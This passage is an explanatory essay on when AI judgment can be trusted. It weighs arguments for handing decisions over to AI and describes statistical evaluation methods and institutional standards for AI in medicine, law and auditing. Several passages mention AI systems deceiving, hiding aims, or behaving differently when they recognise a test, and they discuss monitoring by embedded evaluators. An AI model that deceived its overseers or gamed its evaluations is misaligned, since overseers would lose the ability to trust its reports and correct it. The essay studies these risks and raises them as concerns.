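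He suggests the level of top human experts as a reasonable target. Those experts disagree strongly about what should be done, but he guesses that their level of judgment would be enough, because a large amount of AI labour could test many approaches at once. The standard is still demanding, since the AI would have to maintain it through the equivalent of decades of work.

The first such systems wouldn't have to be perfect, because one of their tasks would be to make their successors more trustworthy. If each generation leaves its successor with 80% as many serious flaws as it had, about a third remain after five generations. At 120%, there would be about two and a half times the original number. Greenblatt hopes for the first pattern and is fairly confident that something like it is possible, but says it is unclear how easy it would be to achieve.

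He would test the conditions by watching how systems behave, after ruling out problems that would make the tests misleading, such as a system acting differently because it recognises a test. The difficulty is that good behaviour on work people can check has to carry over to work they can't. He admits that the essay doesn't make clear exactly what is needed.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) for the research group Forethought, argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. The essay adds that AI should revise its values in response to argument, since locking in today's values might make serious mistakes permanent. Greenblatt, by contrast, wants people to keep control of long-run decisions about values, such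 as how to govern the Earth.

Bentham's Bulldog also sets conditions. The AI should have no hidden aims, be good at philosophy, remain open to changing its values, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and be intelligent enough for the decisions it makes. It should have succeeded at lower-stakes decisions, such as running a company. Handing over most decisions would be justified only if the AI were immensely superior.

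The hardest condition to test is philosophical ability. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI is better than the best people at philosophy. They could recognise a clever argument, but if an AI reached a moral conclusion that nearly everyone found repugnant, they would have no independent way to tell whether it was a discovery or an error. Bentham's Bulldog compares the arrangement to electing representatives, but voters can remove a representative whose conclusions they reject, while people who had given AI control of the legal system might not be able to remove the AI.

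### What does delay cost?

Greenblatt would prefer to buy more time, and warns that handing over in a rush would pose huge risks. But he also thinks it would be a mistake to put off the handover while continuing to build more capable systems. More capable systems are harder to oversee and may be more likely to deceive, so he favours handing over to the least capable systems that can do the job. "Early" here means early in the growth of AI's abilities, which needn't be soon.

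People disagree about how much danger other AI projects pose, and that can determine whether delaying a handover is safer. Suppose a handover today has a 20% chance of going disastrously wrong, six more months of testing would reduce that to 12%, and handing over would end the danger from other AI projects. Handing over now then gives an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If there is a 3% chance that another project causes a disaster during those six months, waiting gives about an 85% chance (0.97 × 0.88). If the outside risk is 15%, waiting gives only about 75%.

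People who want an early handover think that the outside risk is large or that waiting won't make the AI much safer. The second belief is plausible if developers spend the six months making the AI more powerful, because it would then be harder to test. People who want to wait expect more from the tests, or think that governments and companies could reduce the outside risk by slowing down together. Waiting also preserves the chance of such an agreement, which a disastrous handover would end.

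The calculation makes an early handover look better than it is, because it assumes that the handover would remove the outside danger entirely. Greenblatt guesses that AI with a good start and about a month's lead over rivals would have perhaps a 90% chance or more of managing the risks. No experiment supports a figure like this yet. Partial handovers are easier to defend, because people can give AI the tasks it does well and keep those, such as strategy, where they have less reason to trust it.

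For ordinary decisions, delay usually does less harm and mistakes are easier to undo. A charity that doubts an AI's strategy can try it in one town first.

### Evidence without an answer key

People can still learn something about judgment they can't check directly, because much advice contains parts they can check, such as calculations, citations and claims about what an experiment found. Suppose a sound adviser makes a checkable error in 10% of reports and an unsound one in 50%, and a reader thinks an adviser is equally likely to be either. Finding an error should lower the chance that the adviser is sound from 50% to 17%, while finding none should raise it only to 64%. Correct details are therefore weaker evidence for a plan than errors are against it.

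Checking a model's consistency can reveal errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions twice, with only the labels changed, and contradicts itself on 30. If each question has a right answer, one answer in each of those 30 pairs is wrong, so at least 15% of the model's 200 answers are wrong. The other 140 answers could also be wrong, so a consistency check can set an upper limit on a model's accuracy but can't show that the model is accurate.

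Questions that are settled later provide the best evidence about an AI's judgment in research and strategy. Researchers can record an AI's predictions and wait, or give it only what people knew before some past discovery and see whether it reaches the same result. They also need human experts' predictions on the same questions to know how hard the questions were. The method is slow, and newer models may already know the answers. It also favours questions that events can settle, which include few moral questions.

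Finally, an AI's success in checkable domains may carry over to others. The evidence so far isn't encouraging, since Chiu and colleagues found that scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict scores for moral reasoning. But if Zhu and Lazar are right about the faults in the scoring, those faults may have hidden a real connection. Researchers could test for carry-over more directly by choosing a field with known answers, keeping those answers out of a model's training, and seeing whether judgment learned elsewhere works there. Repeated success across very different fields would be a reason to expect sound judgment in a new one, though a field with no known answers might still be different.

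## What do institutions require before they rely on AI judgment?

Hospitals, courts and regulators have to set rules for relying on AI now, while much about its reliability is still unknown. Their rules differ in the evidence they require, the authority they give the AI, and how that authority can be withdrawn. Most were written to prevent harm from bad systems, and few account for the harm caused by not using a good one.

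### Permission in stages

In October 2026 Utah began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to adults who haven't seen a doctor. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample every month, plus every case that involved a side effect or was escalated to a human. To move up a stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

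Suppose the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors. By the earlier 3/*n* rule, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%. The exact limit is the rate *p* at which 100 cases without an error would have only a 5% chance, or (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 3%

A run of 100 cases without an error is good evidence that the error rate is below about 3%, but not that it is below 1%. After 500 cases without an error, the upper limit on the error rate is about 0.6%. A harm that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 90% chance of not appearing in the first 100 patients and a 61% chance of not appearing in the first 500. If 100,000 people later used the app, the harm would affect about 100 of them.

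A 3% limit may be acceptable for acne because the wrong cream rarely does lasting damage. The system can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin and can't treat children, pregnant patients or severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the state demands more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo, which is what the threshold rule recommends.

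Nolla also has evidence beyond the first 100 patients. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had already tested the system on more than 10,000 cases. If none of those had contained a serious error, the limit would be about 0.03%. But he gave no error count, and the test cases may not resemble what patients photograph and type at home.

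The 95% target is hard to interpret without knowing how often physicians agree with each other. If two physicians would agree on 92% of such cases, a physician who took the same test on 100 patients would have only about an 18% chance of passing. Under Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies are expected to publish the AI's rate of disagreement with physicians next to a measured rate for physicians among themselves, which partly addresses this problem. Finding mistakes that the AI and physicians share still requires looking at what happens to patients, because agreement rates don't show them.

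Licensed doctors don't have to show 95% agreement with colleagues before prescribing an acne cream. But the stages resemble medical training, in which junior doctors work under close supervision that loosens as they gain experience.

The state can withdraw permission from the AI much more easily than from a doctor. It can end the agreement at any time and for any reason, and the agreement expires after 12 months unless the state extends it. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then needs a physician's approval again.

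The safeguards are weakest against harms that nobody reports. Suppose that in the third stage the system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month, and in 10 of them it mistakes another skin condition for acne and the patients don't realise. A 10% sample of the prescriptions has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the 10, and the reviewer might take a single case for an isolated mistake.

The state has also tried to make liability clear. Every prescription goes out under a human physician's licence, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or self-insure. The agreement between Nolla and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the system's outputs. A patient would therefore have someone to sue, although in the third stage the physician named on a prescription may never have seen it.

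### A dispute over an earlier pilot

Utah had already let an AI from another company, Doctronic, renew existing prescriptions. According to Fortune (2026), state officials hoped this would prevent gaps in medication and help rural areas with too few clinicians, so they had considered the harm that refusing AI could do. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026. The AI office refused. It found that the platform was "operating safely at the standard of care", as quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

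About three months into the pilot, the office wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* update that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. It also had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Checking safety first is sensible, but officials may then have to decide whether to stop a pilot before they know what patients would lose.

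The office later made one of its tests more informative. Doctronic could originally move to the next phase after 250 renewals in total, but now it needs 250 for each group of medications. If there were ten equally common groups, the old rule would have required only about 25 renewals for each. With no errors in 25 renewals, the upper limit on the error rate is about 11%, compared with 1.2% for 250.

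Critics also worry about who does the testing. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the critic Bressman compares today's approach to AI with American medicine in the early 20th century, before national standards for training and licensing existed. Utah now says evaluators from outside the company will vet new proposals.

### What a randomised trial adds

The Swedish mammography trial offers much stronger evidence. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. The AI helped radiologists find suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. So the AI's score determined whether a second radiologist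 read a mammogram, but the AI couldn't clear a woman on its own.

The main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more.

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
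| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI probably didn't increase interval cancers by as much as 20%, but not that it reduced them. Even with more than 100,000 women, the upper limit was only just below 20%, because there were roughly 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. A pilot with a few hundred patients would have shown almost nothing about an outcome this rare.

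The evidence for improved detection is stronger. Sánchez describes an interim analysis of about 80,000 women in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. In the final comparison, the share of cancers found was higher with AI by a statistically significant margin, and radiologists had fewer mammograms to read.

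An AI that matches expert radiologists on old scans still needs testing on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's mammography system with radiologists on 115,973 old scans from Britain's National Health Service. It followed women for 39 months, so it could also count cancers that the original radiologists had missed. The AI detected 54.1% of the cancers and the first radiologist 43.7%, but the AI was slightly worse at clearing healthy women. When the researchers then ran the system at 12 clinical sites without letting it affect care, the new scans differed so much from the old ones that the researchers had to reset the score at which it flagged a scan.

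Old scans also can't show how radiologists will behave once they have the AI. They might search less carefully or ignore its warnings. A trial measures the combined effect of the AI and people's reactions to it. Because women are randomly assigned to each kind of screening, any difference between the groups larger than chance would produce must come from the screening rather than from differences between the women.

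The Swedish trial also judged screening with and without AI by the same test, counting the cancers each missed. The comparison therefore shows the harm from refusing the AI as well as from accepting it. But the trial tested radiologists working with an AI, so it gives no direct evidence about an AI that reads scans alone. Finding more cancers also doesn't prove that more women will survive, since some of those cancers would never have harmed them.

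### Oversight under European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

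These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one-sided. It warns about automation bias but doesn't mention algorithm aversion, and an overseer who rejects every correct recommendation could still satisfy it. It also sets no maximum error rate for the AI and the person together, although a right to override helps only if the overseer can tell good advice from bad. And it doesn't require an employer who relies entirely on a human recruiter to have someone watch for that recruiter's mistakes.

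### AI evidence in American courts

In American federal courts, AI output can face a weaker test than a human expert's testimony. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets an expert testify only if the testimony rests on enough facts and on reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by submitting an AI's output without an expert witness. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to such output, although according to Law360 it would exempt basic scientific instruments.

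Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives an example from Rule 707's drafters, a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a physician missed a diagnosis. The rule would make the court ask how the AI reached that conclusion, as it would if a human expert had written the report.

The rule is not in force. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish it for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. A year later the committee decided not to advance it. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), the decision put any version more than three years from taking effect. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the committee planned a small conference for autumn 2026 to gather more views.

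The American Bar Association opposes the proposed rule on AI evidence because it thinks the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis. Others feared that the rule would encourage parties to submit AI evidence without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that courts can already admit such evidence, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. If she is right, leaving the rules unchanged won't keep AI evidence out and might let it in with less scrutiny.

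Another objection is that a standard written for human experts may not test an AI in the same way. In testimony to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), one witness argued that judges shouldn't each have to translate language written for human experts into terms that fit algorithms. An opposing lawyer can ask a human expert under oath why she dismissed a test result. With an AI, the nearest equivalent may be to change that result and run the system again. This could be more informative, but only if the lawyer has access to the system.

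Rule 707 also doesn't explicitly account for the harm of excluding sound evidence. A patient whose doctor missed a diagnosis might lose the case because they couldn't afford to prove that the AI was reliable. The same problem arises with human experts under Rule 702, so it bears on how strict both tests should be and doesn't justify an easier test for AI.

### Examiners inside AI companies

None of these standards would easily reveal that a developer had trained a model to favour certain answers, or that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Detecting either may require access to the company itself. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that it had given access similar to its own employees' to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports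 but can require narrow redactions.

The following month, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This access can provide evidence about honesty and control that a hospital could never collect from its own cases. But it doesn't give evaluators the power to approve or withdraw a model, as a licensing board can grant or revoke a doctor's license. Their reports lead to action only if the company, its customers or a government responds. A hospital also can't learn from these reports how often the model misdiagnoses children, or how many patients suffer because the hospital hasn't adopted it.

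### Should AI face a stricter test than people?

The table compares the five standards.

| Standard | What the AI may do | Who can withdraw its authority | Counts the cost of refusing? | Same test for people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah's acne pilot | Prescribe, with less review over time | The state, at any time | Partly, in yearly reports on benefits | No |
| Swedish trial | Replace the second reader on most scans | The screening programme | Yes | Yes |
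| Article 14 | Advise or decide under oversight | The overseer | No | No |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Serve as evidence | The judge, case by case | No | Yes, in wording |
| Evaluators inside companies | No authority depends on it | Not the evaluators | No | No |

An institution that requires more of an AI than of a person may be demanding a lower error rate, or better evidence of the same error rate. The usual reasons for a stricter test mostly support demanding better evidence.

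Scale is one reason to spend far more on testing an AI model than on testing one doctor. A bad doctor might harm some of the 2,000 patients she sees in a year, while a bad model could harm some of 2 million, so testing the model protects a thousand times as many people. Scale alone doesn't justify demanding a lower error rate, though, because the harm per patient is the same.

Shared errors give some reason to demand a lower error rate. If a fault in a widely used model harmed a thousand patients in the same week, it could overwhelm the people treating them, whereas the same number of unrelated mistakes over several years would not.

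Unclear liability is a reason to fix the law before relying on a system, as Utah tried to do with its insurance and licensing conditions, but it isn't evidence that the system is inaccurate. If patients can get compensation from the company as easily as from a doctor, this reason for a stricter test largely disappears.

AI models are updated often, so a trial may test a version that has been replaced by the time the results are published. This problem rarely arises with doctors. Gommers and colleagues enrolled the first women in their trial of version 1.7 in April 2021 and published the results on interval cancers in January 2026. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares that version with version 2.1 and finds that the share of screen-detected cancers given the highest risk score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, while the share of interval cancers given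 that score barely changed. This suggests that the update was an improvement, but an update could also make a model worse. Requiring another five-year trial for every version would leave hospitals using outdated software. A faster approach would be to test each new version on stored scans, then monitor it closely when clinics start using it.

The main objection to stricter tests is that people can die while a good system waits for approval. Suppose doctors make a fatal error in 10 of every 10,000 cases and an AI makes one in 5 of every 10,000. A regulator who requires the AI to be ten times safer than doctors will keep it out, and 5 more patients will die in every 10,000 cases than if the AI had been used. That is hard to justify to those patients, unless the AI does some other harm that isn't included in these figures.

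Demanding better evidence before using an AI can save lives or lose them, depending partly on how long the evidence takes to gather. Suppose an AI has an 80% chance of saving 5 lives per 10,000 cases and a 20% chance of causing 15 extra deaths. Using it immediately saves 1 life per 10,000 cases on average (0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 15). If a test could show whether the AI saves lives, hospitals could use it only if it does, which would save an average of 4 per 10,000 cases after the test. If hospitals don't use the AI during the test, testing first saves more lives overall as long as fewer than three-quarters of the cases the AI would ever have handled occur in that time. If the AI instead has a 95% chance of saving lives, that limit falls to about a sixth.

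A regulator should demand less additional evidence as the existing evidence gets stronger, and should prefer tests that let some patients benefit in the meantime. A randomised trial does this, because half the participants get the AI from the start. Approving the AI in stages does too, and a doctor can catch many of the early mistakes.
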